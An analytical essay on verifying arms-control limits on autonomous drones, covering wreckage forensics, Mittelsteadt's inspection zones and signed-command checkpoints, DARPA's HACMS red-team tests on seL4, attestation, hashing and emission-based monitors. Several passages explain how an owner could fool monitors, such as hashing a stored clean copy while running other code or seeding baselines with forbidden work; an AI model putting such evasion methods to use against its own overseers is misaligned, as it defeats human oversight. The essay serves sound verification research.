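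These obstacles have already appeared in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that an intercepted Molniya had a separate circuit that would blow it up when someone opened the top cover. Beskrestnov said the circuit was meant to prevent anyone from examining the drone. Finding readable memory in Zaporizhzhia was therefore partly luck. Russia could easily encrypt the storage, and a treaty that relied on reading it would give every army another reason to encrypt theirs.

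Kallenborn also proposes two rules for judging the hardware. The first is that a drone that seems unable to receive remote input probably operated autonomously. The later V2Us and the Zaporizhzhia Molniyas show that this rule is useful, provided that investigators also rule out the possibility that the drone merely flew to preset coordinates. The second is that an AI chip does not by itself prove that a weapon has autonomous capabilities, but the absence of one is strong evidence that it lacks them.

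Some of the Russian evidence supports Kallenborn's rule about missing chips. The study by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN associates finding and classifying targets with Jetson-class modules, and the strongest claims of autonomous target selection in Ukraine all concern drones with a Jetson. Software on less capable hardware, comparable to a Raspberry Pi 4, can do simpler jobs, such as navigating by camera or keeping a drone pointed at a target that an operator has chosen. But the Kh-101 cruise missile navigates autonomously without an AI chip. It matches pictures of the ground using an Intel i386, a 1980s processor design, at about 25 megahertz. The rule therefore fails if "autonomous capabilities" includes navigation.

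The pattern is partly circular for target selection, because Ukrainian specialists who find a Jetson suspect autonomy and look for more evidence. If a drone with a hobby computer and no AI chip chose its own target, they might record it as having an ordinary tracker and investigate no further. Such a drone is quite possible, since an ordinary processor can run a small detector fast enough to find a truck.

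The rule that a missing AI chip means a drone is not autonomous would also weaken once owners knew about it. If 95% of autonomous drones and 30% of remotely operated ones carry an AI chip, a missing chip is 14 times as likely in a remotely operated drone as in an autonomous one (70% against 5%). An investigator who initially put the chance of autonomy at 50% would lower it to about 7% after finding no chip. But if half the autonomous drones used ordinary processors instead, the ratio would fall to 1.4, and the investigator would lower the estimate only to 42%. These percentages are invented, but a treaty that treated a missing chip as proof of compliance would push the real ones in the same direction.

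A drone may have carried a chip that investigators don't find in its wreckage, because the chip shattered in the explosion or someone took it. Investigators should conclude that the chip was never there only when the drone is largely intact and they can account for all the wiring.

### Why wreckage says little about stockpiles

Investigators can examine a wrecked weapon without permission from its owner, who can no longer protect any secrets aboard. The finder may be more reluctant to share those secrets than the owner was, since revealing what investigators learned about a drone's camera or code would help the enemy fix the drone's flaws. A later software update cannot change a finding about what a particular drone did on a particular day.

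The finding does not extend far beyond that drone. Russia launched 2,200 Molniya-2s in one month, and the Times reporters saw computers from two Molniyas. Wrecks are also not a random sample like the one treaty inspectors would draw from a declared fleet. Investigators get only drones that were launched, came down where Ukraine could reach them, and did not burn or explode, so duds are easier to study than drones that worked. If an army sends its experimental drones to one city, specialists there will find many of them and specialists elsewhere may find none. Investigators therefore cannot infer the share of AI drones in an army's stockpile from their share among the wrecks.

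The weapons in the warehouse can also change quickly. Someone who studied a V2U in July 2025 would have reported that an operator could reach it over a mobile phone network, but by October this was no longer true of the drones Ukraine was recovering. Russia could also have changed the software on drones still waiting for launch.

A state at peace leaves hardly any wreckage to examine. It could build and store thousands of autonomous drones, and Kallenborn's investigators would learn of them only after the first attack. If that attack used the whole stockpile, the evidence would come too late to meet Paul Nitze's standard of timely detection, though it could still support sanctions or a prosecution.

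## Inspecting only the parts that control the weapon

Investigators can study wreckage only after an attack. To check weapons in peacetime, inspectors need the owner to open them. They would most like to see the software, because it may be the only difference between an autonomous drone and a remotely operated one. Altmann wrote in Lawfare that armed forces would certainly see software inspections as much too intrusive. Mittelsteadt proposes a compromise in which the owner opens only the parts that can fire the weapon.

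According to Mittelsteadt, experts have usually assumed that inspectors must see everything, because any part they skipped could hide an AI program that controls the weapon's release. Few owners would agree to that. If one did, the inspectors would have a lot of code to check. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes an unmanned helicopter that originally had 87,000 lines of C++ on just one of its two computers, not counting the Linux operating system.

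Mittelsteadt argues that AI in one part of a weapon often matters only if it can send orders to a part that a human is supposed to control. An iPhone, for example, contains both Siri, which uses AI, and a flashlight app, which doesn't. Apple would presumably be much more willing to show inspectors the code for the flashlight than the code for the phone's operating system.

### Open and closed zones

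Under this proposal, every part of the weapon is in either a verification zone or a quarantine zone. Inspectors may examine the hardware, the code or both in a verification zone. A quarantine zone stays closed to them, and they presume that it contains AI. The zones can be separate pieces of hardware or separate programs on one computer.

Under this presumption, inspectors don't have to prove anything about code they can't see. They start at the weapon release and work backwards, listing every part that can send it a command, then every part that can send a command to those parts, and so on. If every chain runs through open parts to a human operator, AI in the closed zones can't fire the weapon, but if any chain leads into a closed zone, the inspectors have to assume that AI there could fire it.

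An owner who knows in advance which parts inspectors will open can keep secret technology out of them. Mittelsteadt therefore wants states to agree on standard zones for inspection. They could also agree to label the parts in those zones, make them easy to reach and explain the code in comments. Militaries would still look for a technical edge, but in the parts inspectors don't open.

The simplest way to separate two zones is an air gap, with no connection between them. If the zones have to communicate, Mittelsteadt proposes a checkpoint, a single interface through which all commands enter the open zone. The checkpoint identifies the source of each command and blocks commands from sources that lack permission. Its program could be short enough for an inspector to read and understand. Sending every command through one point might slow the weapon down, and Mittelsteadt leaves policymakers to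 decide whether the delay is worth it.

A checkpoint can also let some messages through from a closed zone. Mittelsteadt calls this a "centaur checkpoint". A navigation AI could send the weapon a target's coordinates, for example, but not the order to fire.

Mittelsteadt leaves the detailed design to engineers. One option would be digital signatures. A signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. Suppose a checkpoint accepts an order to fire only if the operator's console signed it within the last two seconds and gave it a number that the console has not used before:

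| Message | Where it comes from | Checkpoint's response |
|---|---|---|
| Target coordinates | AI in a closed zone | Accept |
| "Fire", unsigned | AI in a closed zone | Reject: no signature |
| "Fire", signed one second ago | Operator's console | Accept |
| The same order again | A recording in a closed zone | Reject: old number |
| "Fire", signed 40 seconds ago | Operator's console, after a delay in a closed zone | Reject: too late |

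Without the time limit, a closed computer might hold back the operator's order until a different truck came into view, which would mean the computer had chosen the target instead of the operator.

### The example drone, inspected twice

The small bomb-dropping drone from earlier had one processor that ran nearly everything. Suppose the owner redesigns it for inspection by giving the bomb release its own small controller, which accepts commands only from a second radio receiver. The controller and that receiver are open to inspection, while the main computer, which handles the camera, navigation and video link, stays closed.

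The inspectors begin at the clamp that holds the bomb. One wire runs from the clamp to the controller, and another from the controller to the receiver. An X-ray of the circuit board shows no hidden connection to the main computer. The inspectors read the programs on the controller and receiver, which check the signature on each command and switch the clamp. They also confirm that neither part has an AI chip or enough ordinary computing power to run a target detector. Finally, they ask the operator to send a signed command and an unsigned one, and only the signed command opens the clamp.

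The inspectors may now conclude that the closed computer has no wired route to the release. But the computer has a radio transmitter for the video. If the owner has given the computer a copy of the operator's secret key, it could broadcast a signed order to the drone's own receiver. The inspectors can't search a closed computer for a key. The owner could solve this by fitting the operator's console with a signing chip that generates the key internally and never lets it out. If the inspectors could examine that chip, they could conclude that no AI on the drone can drop the bomb without an order from the console. They still wouldn't know whether a person or a computer was giving the orders.

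Now suppose the drone has only one receiver, which feeds the closed main computer. That computer decodes the operator's command and tells the controller to open the clamp. The inspectors can trace the clamp to the controller and the controller to the closed computer, but they have to stop there. They can't tell whether the computer only relays the operator's orders or runs a model that generates its own.

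The inspectors may conclude only that they can't rule out AI control. This is not evidence of a violation, since an honest owner might choose this wiring to save weight and money. A treaty would have to state what happens to weapons that inspectors cannot clear. Owners would have little reason to build open zones if such weapons counted as legal, but treating them as illegal would probably put many existing drones in breach as soon as the treaty took effect.

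The owner could fix this drone without rewiring it by having the console sign each order and the open controller check the signature. The closed computer would relay the orders, and it could fail to deliver one but could not forge one. The radio could also stay closed, which many owners would prefer because a radio's methods of resisting jamming are valuable secrets. The inspectors would still have to examine the signing chip in the console.

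Zones are much less useful for drones that dive into their targets, such as the Lancet, V2U and Molniya. These drones have no bomb to release, so their steering determines what they hit. The owner could put the fuse in an open zone so the warhead could explode only after a signed order. But once the operator had armed the fuse, AI in a closed zone could steer the drone into anything within reach. An open part could disarm the fuse outside a small area chosen by the operator, but it would need to know the drone's position reliably, which is hard when the enemy is jamming satellite navigation. Otherwise, the owner would have to open the steering as well, exposing much of what the zones are meant to protect.

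### Attacking a helicopter from its own camera

All of this depends on whether a closed zone can be kept from reaching an open one. The best evidence comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to protect vehicles against hackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that DARPA began by giving a "red team" of professional hackers six weeks with each vehicle, including its documents and source code. The hackers connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Cofer and colleagues report that within an hour the red team also broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

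DARPA's own summary, *HACMS*, traces the problem to monolithic software, in which a hacker who breaks into one piece can reach everything else. The remedy was to divide the software into compartments using seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and it controls what memory each program can use and which other programs it can contact. Under seL4, a program needs explicit permission for each. If the camera software has no permission to write to the navigation software's memory, the kernel blocks every attempt.

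Ordinary kernels also separate programs, but hackers can use bugs to get past the barriers. seL4's developers wrote a computer-checked mathematical proof that the kernel's code meets its specification. They also proved that no program can gain permissions or change data unless the system's policy allows it. Fisher and colleagues report that the kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and the proof about 480,000. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took another 11.

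*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the researchers' account of the project, explains how Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the flight. They first put the existing software, including Linux, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on top of seL4. This let them split the software into compartments with narrow channels between them, though it didn't make anything safer by itself. They then rewrote the most important parts, such as the link to the ground station. They expected the camera software to have security holes, so they left it on ordinary Linux in its own compartment, where they no longer needed to trust it.

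The red team then received full administrator rights inside the camera compartment, as if it had already broken in. It again had six weeks and all the source code. According to Fisher and colleagues, the team could not get out of the compartment or disrupt either aircraft. In one test, the team attacked from inside the compartment while the quadcopter was flying. The attack destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

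In February 2017 the researchers repeated the experiment on the helicopter in flight, with a safety pilot aboard. One attack used malicious camera software to try to change the route, and another used a virus on a USB stick supposedly plugged in during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course and the pilot never touched the controls.

In Mittelsteadt's terms, the camera compartment was a quarantine zone and the flight controls were the critical function. The experiments show that engineers can build a barrier between the two in a real military aircraft, and that skilled attackers who start in the camera compartment can fail to get through it. None of the tests involved a weapon release, but a release should be easier to isolate because it needs far fewer kinds of command than a helicopter's flight controls.

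### What HACMS proved

DARPA's summary goes too far in saying that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck in the camera compartment. The researchers had proved theorems about the kernel and parts of the software that sets up the compartments, but not about the whole aircraft. They argued only informally that the kernel's properties made the helicopter secure. The proof for the program that creates the compartments at start-up covered a precise model of that program, not its actual code. The computer that moved the helicopter's controls ran a commercial operating system without such a proof, which the engineers accepted because the mission computer shielded it from the outside world.

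The rest of the evidence is the red team's failure. In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and found no breach of isolation in the verified components. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that still threatens drones relying on the HACMS approach alone.

The proofs also don't cover timing channels, in which one program signals to another by, for example, varying how long it keeps the processor busy. Abstracts from the seL4 Summit (2026), a conference on the kernel, show that researchers are still working on a proof that the kernel prevents them. This gap is a smaller problem for arms control than for the owner's secrecy. A closed AI could use timing to pass an order to the release only if the release software was watching for the signal, and inspectors would have read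 that software. But a program in the open zone might pick up secrets from the closed one.

A bigger problem for inspectors is that HACMS assumed an honest owner. The researchers took the hardware to be correct and considered only attackers who knew everything about the vehicle but had no physical access to it. Under a treaty, inspectors must guard against the owner, who builds the circuit board, installs the kernel and decides which compartments may communicate. HACMS therefore shows that an honest state can build a drone whose closed parts cannot fire the weapon, but not that an inspector can tell this drone from a dishonest copy.

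To do that, the inspectors would have to check the list of permissions and confirm that the drone was running the genuine kernel. seL4 is open source, so they could compare the installed kernel with the published code. They would also have to rule out hardware that bypasses the kernel. Some devices can write directly to a computer's memory, and the HACMS designs rely on special circuits to restrict this access. An owner could also add a hidden circuit to the processor, which inspectors could hardly find without destroying the chip.

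Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, run into the same difficulty with security processors that would sit beside an AI chip and prove how its owner uses it. They suggest that states might use these processors to show that their drones require a human in the loop, but they call binding guarantees for military systems "still quite speculative". The open questions they list include how other states could check that the owner had installed the processor correctly without learning too much about the rest of the weapon, and how to stop the owner from swapping the processor for an unrestricted chip when war breaks out. Mittelsteadt's zones have the same weakness after an inspection, so that proposal also includes seals on the software and monitors that stay on the weapon.

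### Shared computers and old weapons

Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide easily. The extreme case is a small drone with a single computer, where any checkpoint would have to be a program running alongside the drone's other software.

Such a checkpoint conflicts with another part of the proposal. Mittelsteadt expects owners to refuse access to the operating system and suggests treating it as a black box. But an ordinary operating system can change the memory of any program it runs, including the checkpoint. If inspectors presume that an operating system they cannot examine contains AI, they must also presume that the AI can send commands that appear to come from the checkpoint. A software checkpoint running on such a system therefore cannot pass the test.

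HACMS suggests how the owner could keep its operating system secret during an inspection. The operating system can run as a guest in a closed compartment, as Linux did on the helicopter, while inspectors examine the seL4 kernel underneath. This reveals little, because anyone can download seL4.

This isn't yet a complete solution for the computers in today's AI drones. The seL4 Summit abstracts report that the security proofs now cover 64-bit Arm processors, the same family as the Jetson's. But the Jetson has six cores, and the abstracts describe only a preliminary idea for proving a version that can share work among many cores. For a small drone, it would probably be easier to give the release its own simple controller, as in the redesigned example.

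Adding zones to large weapons would take more work, since their software needs long testing after every major change. Mittelsteadt replies that arms control has always taken time. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and was still disarming in 2021, with the aim of finishing in 2023. Zones could be built into new weapons from the start and added to older ones gradually.

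Armies may also want compartments for their own protection. DARPA announced in *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) that the US Air Force would apply tools based on mathematical proof to the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, in a project lasting about 24 months. Testing a typical software upgrade on such a weapon can take 12 to 18 months, and the Air Force hopes the tools will shorten this. MilitarySpot's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With DOD Cybersecurity* reports plans for a red team to attack each weapon in the programme before and after the changes.

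The Reaper project does not yet amount to a verification zone. The tools will analyse past versions of the drone's software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, but the announcement does not mention isolating the weapon release. Collins Aerospace (2025) came closer by putting its existing drone autonomy software into a sealed compartment on seL4 and controlling everything that went in and out, though so far only in simulation.

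### Would open parts help hackers?

Mittelsteadt accepts that more transparency increases the risk of cyberattack and asks states to weigh that against the benefits of a treaty. HACMS provides a better answer, because its red team had all the source code and still failed to break in. A well-built open zone therefore needs to keep only its keys secret, and inspectors never need to see them. But an open zone with ordinary, buggy software would be dangerous, because a rival who found a flaw in the release controller might drop the bomb or prevent the owner from dropping it.

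Even perfect software can't protect the radio link, which Cofer and colleagues assume an attacker can always jam. A drone that fires only on a signed order from the ground can't attack while the link is jammed. An army that wants autonomy mainly to get around jamming would be hurt much more by this than by losing a few software secrets.

### The other end of the radio link

HACMS assumes that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. This is sensible for security because the owner should decide what the aircraft does. But it means a signature shows only which key signed an order. If a computer at the ground station picks out a truck and signs the order to fire, the drone's checkpoint will accept it.

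Mittelsteadt's rule that inspectors trace commands to a human source implies that the open zone must extend to the operator's console on the ground. The console's button and the circuit from it to the signing chip would have to be open to inspection, and no other computer could have a connection that let it request a signature. Inspectors could check the console in much the same way as they check the release. They would have to check every console with a valid key, and the owner would have to declare them all.

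The signing chip could also require evidence that a person is present. *A-Tag* (2026) describes a device that checks for a live human, without identifying them, and then signs a file with a key held in its own hardware. The device was designed for documents and messages, not weapons, and it would have to work quickly and reliably for a soldier under fire. It also wouldn't show that the person had decided anything, since someone could satisfy the sensor while a computer chose the targets.

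The most serious objection is that human approval may be nominal. One operator might oversee 20 drones, each with AI that proposes one target a minute, so a new proposal would appear every three seconds. If the operator approved nearly all of them, the AI would in practice be choosing the targets. Inspectors would still clear all 20 drones, because they could trace every firing order through open parts to a human. A centaur checkpoint makes this arrangement easy because it lets AI supply the coordinates and requires a human only for the order to fire.

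States could tighten the rules by having a checkpoint enforce a gap of at least 30 seconds between orders from the same console, which would cut the maximum from 1,200 orders an hour to 120. Inspectors could verify that limit by reading the code, but not whether the operator spent the 30 seconds looking at the picture.

A stricter rule would forbid AI from proposing targets and require the console's display to be in the open zone, so inspectors could check that it showed only plain video. But the video comes from the drone's closed computer, which could draw a box around a truck before sending the picture. To prevent this, the owner would have to connect the camera directly to an open video compressor, and inspectors could then learn how good the camera was. Armies would also lose a tool that may help operators spot both ambulances and tanks.

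Zones would still limit an operator who approved every attack, because each one would need a working link and a press of the button. One person could not launch a thousand drones and leave them to choose and bomb targets unattended.

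## Monitors left on a weapon after inspection

Suppose inspectors clear the redesigned drone in the morning after reading the program on its release controller, which opens the clamp only after a signed order from the operator's console. That afternoon, a technician connects a laptop and loads a program that also accepts orders from the drone's main computer. The hardware looks the same, but the inspectors' finding is no longer true.

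Mittelsteadt concedes that an inspection gives certainty only in the very short term, which Altmann considers a reason not to rely on inspecting software at all. Mittelsteadt suggests keeping a check in place after the inspectors leave. They could keep a fingerprint of the code or a scrambled copy of it, or attach a sensor that detects changes in the computer's radio emissions. These measures are meant to reveal changes to the software so that the inspectors can come back and look, but they would not stop the owner from changing it.

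### Who computes the hash?

After inspectors read the code, they can record its fingerprint, or hash, and compare it with a new one on the next visit. The owner could still run other software between visits and restore the approved version before the inspectors return. Mittelsteadt therefore imagines a "hashing device" on the weapon that hashes the code from time to time and broadcasts the result.

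Mittelsteadt discusses the risk that someone could break the hash function and write a forbidden program with the same hash as the approved one. This is very unlikely. Bitcoin also depends on cryptographic hashing, and nobody has broken its hash function despite the money to be made.

A dishonest owner has a much easier option, because a hash shows that a certain program exists somewhere but not that the weapon is running it. If the drone's own computer does the hashing, its software can keep a copy of the approved program, hash that copy on request and run something else. The inspectors could send a random number for the computer to hash together with the code, which would stop it from repeating an old answer, but it could still hash the stored copy with the new number.

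The inspectors could instead connect their own reader to the drone's memory chip. They would no longer depend on the drone's software, but they would have to be sure that the processor had no other memory to start from.

Attestation is meant to ensure that the hash comes from the program that actually runs. It relies on a protected chip, or a protected part of the main processor, that holds a secret key nobody can read out. When the drone is switched on, a short program that nobody can alter hashes the next program before starting it, and stores the hash in the protected chip. Each program then does the same for the next, up to the flight software. When the inspectors send a random number, the chip signs it together with the stored hashes. A forbidden program can't avoid detection by hashing a clean copy of the approved one, because the chip stored the forbidden program's own hash before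 it started.

Some gaps remain. The signed report describes the software at start-up, so it would not change if someone later used a bug to alter the program in memory. It also covers only the processors that take part, so a second computer elsewhere in the drone could run anything. Most seriously, the inspectors have to trust a chip that the owner possesses and may have made. Some builders of warhead detectors gave up on modern chips because of the same problem.

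Attestation is more developed for data centres than for weapons. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses it as a way to show that reports on an AI chip's activity come from that chip. But even in data centres, the attested firmware needed to monitor what chips are computing does not yet exist, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

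Hashing suits a small verification zone much better than a whole drone. The main computer may need new maps and radio settings before each mission, and a hash that covered those files would change every time. Leaving them out would create a loophole, because a machine-learned model is also a file of numbers and the owner could disguise it as data. The release controller needs no such updates. Its program could be short and stay the same for years, so any change in its hash would justify a visit. The owner could also put the program in memory that nobody can rewrite, so that changing it would mean breaking a seal and replacing a chip rather than just loading a file.

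### Scrambled code

Obfuscation scrambles a program so that people can't understand it but a computer can still run it. In Mittelsteadt's proposal, the inspectors would keep the scrambled program and later compare it, line by line, with the one on the weapon. This comparison would reveal a forbidden program even if it had the same hash as the approved one.

This advantage is tiny because such a match is so improbable, and it would come with a serious security risk for the owner. Unlike a hash, a scrambled program can be run, so a rival who obtained it could work out what it does and search it for security holes. Mittelsteadt reported in 2021 that, according to DARPA, undoing the best scrambling then available took about a day's work. DARPA was funding research into stronger methods, but Mittelsteadt judged that obfuscation was probably less secure than hashing for the time being.

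Obfuscation also doesn't solve the bigger problem, which is that the weapon could store the approved scrambled program and run a different one. Inspectors can't tell from scrambled code whether it obeys the treaty, so they would have to read the original first and then watch the owner scramble it.

### A sensor for the drone's emissions

Mittelsteadt's remaining proposal checks the computer while it is running. A processor gives off weak radio waves, known as Van Eck radiation, as the currents in its circuits switch on and off, and the pattern of these waves depends on the instructions the processor is carrying out. With the owner's consent, inspectors would attach a sensor to record the drone running its approved software. The sensor would build a "dictionary" of normal patterns and report any pattern that did not match. It could not identify the new code, but the inspectors would know they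 needed to look again.

Mittelsteadt calls the idea scientifically grounded, citing DARPA-funded research that detected malware "more than 99 percent of the time". On that basis, Mittelsteadt expects monitors to detect violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt".

In *IDEA*, Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019) tested only small devices in a laboratory. They recorded the signal from a clean device and cut it into overlapping snippets, each five millionths of a second long, to make the dictionary. To check a device later, they replaced each snippet of its signal with the closest match in the dictionary. They then measured how much this reconstruction differed from the real signal, and counted a large enough difference as an intrusion.

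In the main experiment, the researchers placed the antenna one to three metres from a circuit board with a simple processor. The processor ran one of three small programs often used to test software-analysis tools. In some runs, the researchers added code that sent a burst of network packets, as in an attack meant to overload a website. In others, they added code that encrypted 16 bytes of data, as ransomware would, and in others they altered the program itself.

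| | Print Tokens | Replace | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean runs | 495 | 553 | 537 |
| Infected runs | 142 | 138 | 144 |
| of which altered programs | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| False positives accepted to catch every altered program | Up to 1% | Up to 1% | Up to 12% |
| Score with antenna at 1 m | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Score with antenna at 3 m | 97.9% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Each score is an "area under the curve", not a detection rate. It is the chance that a randomly chosen infected run looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 50%. A working monitor also needs a threshold for raising the alarm, and a lower threshold means more false alarms. To catch all nine altered versions of Schedule, the researchers had to accept false alarms on up to 12% of clean runs, or about 64 of the 537. An altered program is the closest equivalent to a drone whose owner has changed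 its firing rules, and only 22 of the 2,009 runs contained one.

Khan and colleagues also tested a syringe pump, a soldering-iron controller and a robotic arm, each run by an Arduino, a simple hobby computer. This time they used a magnetic probe. They caught all 75 infected runs with no false alarms in 75 clean ones, even though one of the malicious changes was only two lines of code. The detection result is strong, but 75 clean runs are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 4%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 75 runs.

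### From the laboratory to a drone

The emissions from the Jetson in a Russian attack drone are far more complicated, because it has many cores working at once and normally runs Linux, which runs its own background tasks. When Khan and colleagues switched from their simple board to one with Linux, the smallest intrusion they could detect reliably grew from about 200 instructions to about 800. They left processors with several cores to future research.

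They also warned that the dictionary might become too large for bigger programs, because it has to cover nearly every path through the code. Twenty nested yes-or-no choices already give $2^{20}$ paths, more than a million. On a drone, many of those choices depend on what the camera sees, and no two flights produce the same pictures.

Noise also makes detection harder. In the laboratory, the score was 99.6% when the signal was 100 times as powerful as the noise, 95.2% at ten times and 67.4% at about three times. Khan and colleagues could filter out interference at other frequencies, but not noise close to the processor's clock frequency. A drone's motors and radio are only centimetres from its computer, and an enemy may also be jamming the drone. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that a monitor could raise an alarm every time the weapon entered a new environment.

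Mittelsteadt also mentions that emissions change as chips wear out. This may be less of a problem over a few months. *Utilizing electromagnetic emanations for out-of-band* reports 98% accuracy in tests on 16 industrial controllers, with the training recordings made months before or after the test recordings. However, weapons can spend years in storage.

A newer experiment, funded by South Korea's defence research agency, used hardware closer to a drone's. In *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) placed a tiny probe over each of the four cores of a Raspberry Pi 4. While the cores ran four ordinary tasks, one of them a small neural network, the researchers simulated an intrusion by starting a file search on one core after another. Detection scores were above 99.5% for every core. But the researchers tested only one kind of intrusion, and they kept the processor at a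 fixed clock speed, whereas many computers vary theirs to save power.

Bae and colleagues suggest using the method on missiles and drones during inspections. Opening the case for each inspection would be slow and might make the weapon exceed military limits on stray emissions, so they propose fitting the probes inside and connecting them to ports on the outside. An army would have to design the weapon for this from the start.

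Testing a drone on a bench would remove many of the difficulties. Inspectors could feed the same recorded video into the drone's computer every time, with the motors off and no jammer nearby. But, like power measurements, the test would miss an autonomous mode that stayed switched off. A sensor left on the drone would record nothing while the drone was in a crate, where a cheap attack drone is likely to spend most of its life before its only flight.

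Larger changes are also easier to detect. If the approved drone runs no AI, a method that can pick out a few hundred instructions should easily detect an added target detector that performs 5.5 billion operations on every picture. But if the drone already has a detector that follows a truck after the operator marks it, letting the detector choose the truck might take only a handful of extra instructions. Loading different learned numbers into the same network might be even harder to detect, because the processor would carry out the same steps.

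### A monitor for an AI chip

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a learned baseline on a real AI chip, though in a data centre and with a sensor that measured electric current instead of radio waves. Kimpson recorded the chip during permitted work, which meant running a small language model or sitting idle, and fitted a program to flag anything that looked different. On the test day, the program caught all 188 episodes in which the chip was secretly training a model, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time.

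The results depended heavily on the baseline. With a short baseline recorded on a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. When the baseline left out the idle state, the monitor gave alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice those alarms, but if the owner slipped some forbidden work into the baseline recordings, the monitor could later miss that kind of work without any unusual alarms to warn them.

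For a drone, inspectors would therefore have to record every permitted activity, such as take-off, night flight or flying home after losing the radio link. They would need to repeat the recordings on several days and make sure the owner ran nothing else.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used the same kind of sensor without a baseline for each chip. They could tell with 97% accuracy whether a chip was training a model, running one or doing work unrelated to AI. This might help enforce a treaty that banned all AI from a weapon. Under a treaty that allowed AI for navigation, inspectors would have to distinguish a model that steers from one that picks targets, which neither study attempted.

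### Ten false alarms a day

Suppose monitors check 1,000 weapons once a day, and each check has a 1% chance of flagging a weapon whose software has not changed. If the owner is honest, the result is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10\ \text{false alarms a day, or } 3{,}650\ \text{a year.}$$

Each weapon would have only a 2.6% chance of going a year without a false alarm ($0.99^{365}$). If a team of inspectors could clear one alarm a day, this fleet alone would keep ten teams busy all year. At the 12% rate that Schedule required, the fleet would produce 120 false alarms a day.

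The alarms would still be of some use. If the owner had altered five of the weapons and the monitors always caught them, the inspectors would receive about 15 alarms on the first day, five of them real. Inspectors who followed up an alarm would find an altered weapon one time in three, compared with one time in 200 if they picked weapons at random.

They could also wait for repeated alarms. If false alarms were random, some weapon in the fleet would have them two days in a row about once every ten days, and three days in a row about once every three years. But many would probably not be random, because a worn part, a new camera or a hot hangar could set off the same monitor day after day, just as Kimpson's one-day baseline kept flagging permitted work on other days.

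Limiting false alarms to one a year across the fleet without waiting for repeats would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 365,000. Showing with reasonable confidence that a monitor was that reliable would take more than a million clean checks. The main experiment in *IDEA* included 1,585 clean runs.

Mittelsteadt replies that an imprecise monitor can still be useful if an alarm only prompts a closer look. Kimpson similarly compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which calls for an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. This is reasonable if the closer look is quick and easy. Comparing the hash of a release controller might take minutes, but everyone would soon lose patience if a team had to visit an air base ten times a day. Inspectors might also start ignoring the alarms, including the real ones.

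### What the sensor could give away

Mittelsteadt considered emissions ideal for verification because they were too garbled to expose the weapon's algorithms, but later research has made this much harder to believe. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered a neural network's learned parameters from the emissions of two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano. Ukrainian investigators have found other Jetson models in Russian drones. The researchers needed physical access to the device and a probe close to the chip, roughly what a monitor attached to the weapon would have.

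Emissions can reveal a network's structure from much farther away. Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, used emissions from five consumer graphics processors to work out the number, type and size of the layers in the networks running on them. The method worked at up to six metres and through walls, and it identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy. A rival who knew a network's structure could build a similar one and use it to design images that fool the original. This could include camouflage that hides a tank from a drone's detector. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, list drones among the devices at risk and note that emissions and power use can sometimes reveal a network's inputs as well.

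An owner who took these findings seriously would add shielding, which would reduce what an external sensor could pick up. The two sides could put the sensor inside the shielding and have it show only "changed" or "unchanged", like the information barrier on a warhead detector, but they would then face the same problem of trusting the device.

A deliberately crude sensor might ease the conflict. Gargiulo and Kulp found that recording 256 times less often hardly affected how well they could tell AI from other work. A slow sensor might therefore detect a change in activity while collecting too little detail to copy a network. They did not test how much such slow recordings would still reveal.

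### Radio silence, updates and war

If a monitor broadcasts hashes from a drone, an enemy can use the radio signal to locate it. Altmann rejects real-time monitoring on the battlefield partly because it could give enemies useful information. The monitor could instead store its results until the drone returned to base, but an altered drone might attack before anyone saw them, and a drone that explodes on its target never returns. Even reports sent from a base would reveal details such as how many drones were working and when the army had updated their software.

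Updates would cause trouble in peacetime too. Every bug fix changes the hash, and it may change the emissions enough to require a new baseline. The Russian V2U drone lost its phone modem within a few months in 2025, and its software presumably changed as well. States could handle updates by having inspectors read each new version in advance and add its hash to an approved list. That would be practical for a release controller that seldom changes, but for a drone's navigation software it would require showing inspectors the code repeatedly and would delay fixes that soldiers might need within days.

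Some monitors would cost too much to use on cheap drones. Khan and colleagues used a radio receiver that cost just under $1,000 for some of their tests. They described cost as a major concern for commercial use but thought it acceptable for hospital equipment and military systems, where the device itself is expensive. Fitting 1,000 small drones with such receivers would cost nearly $1 million, about 15 times as much as buying a Raspberry Pi for each drone.

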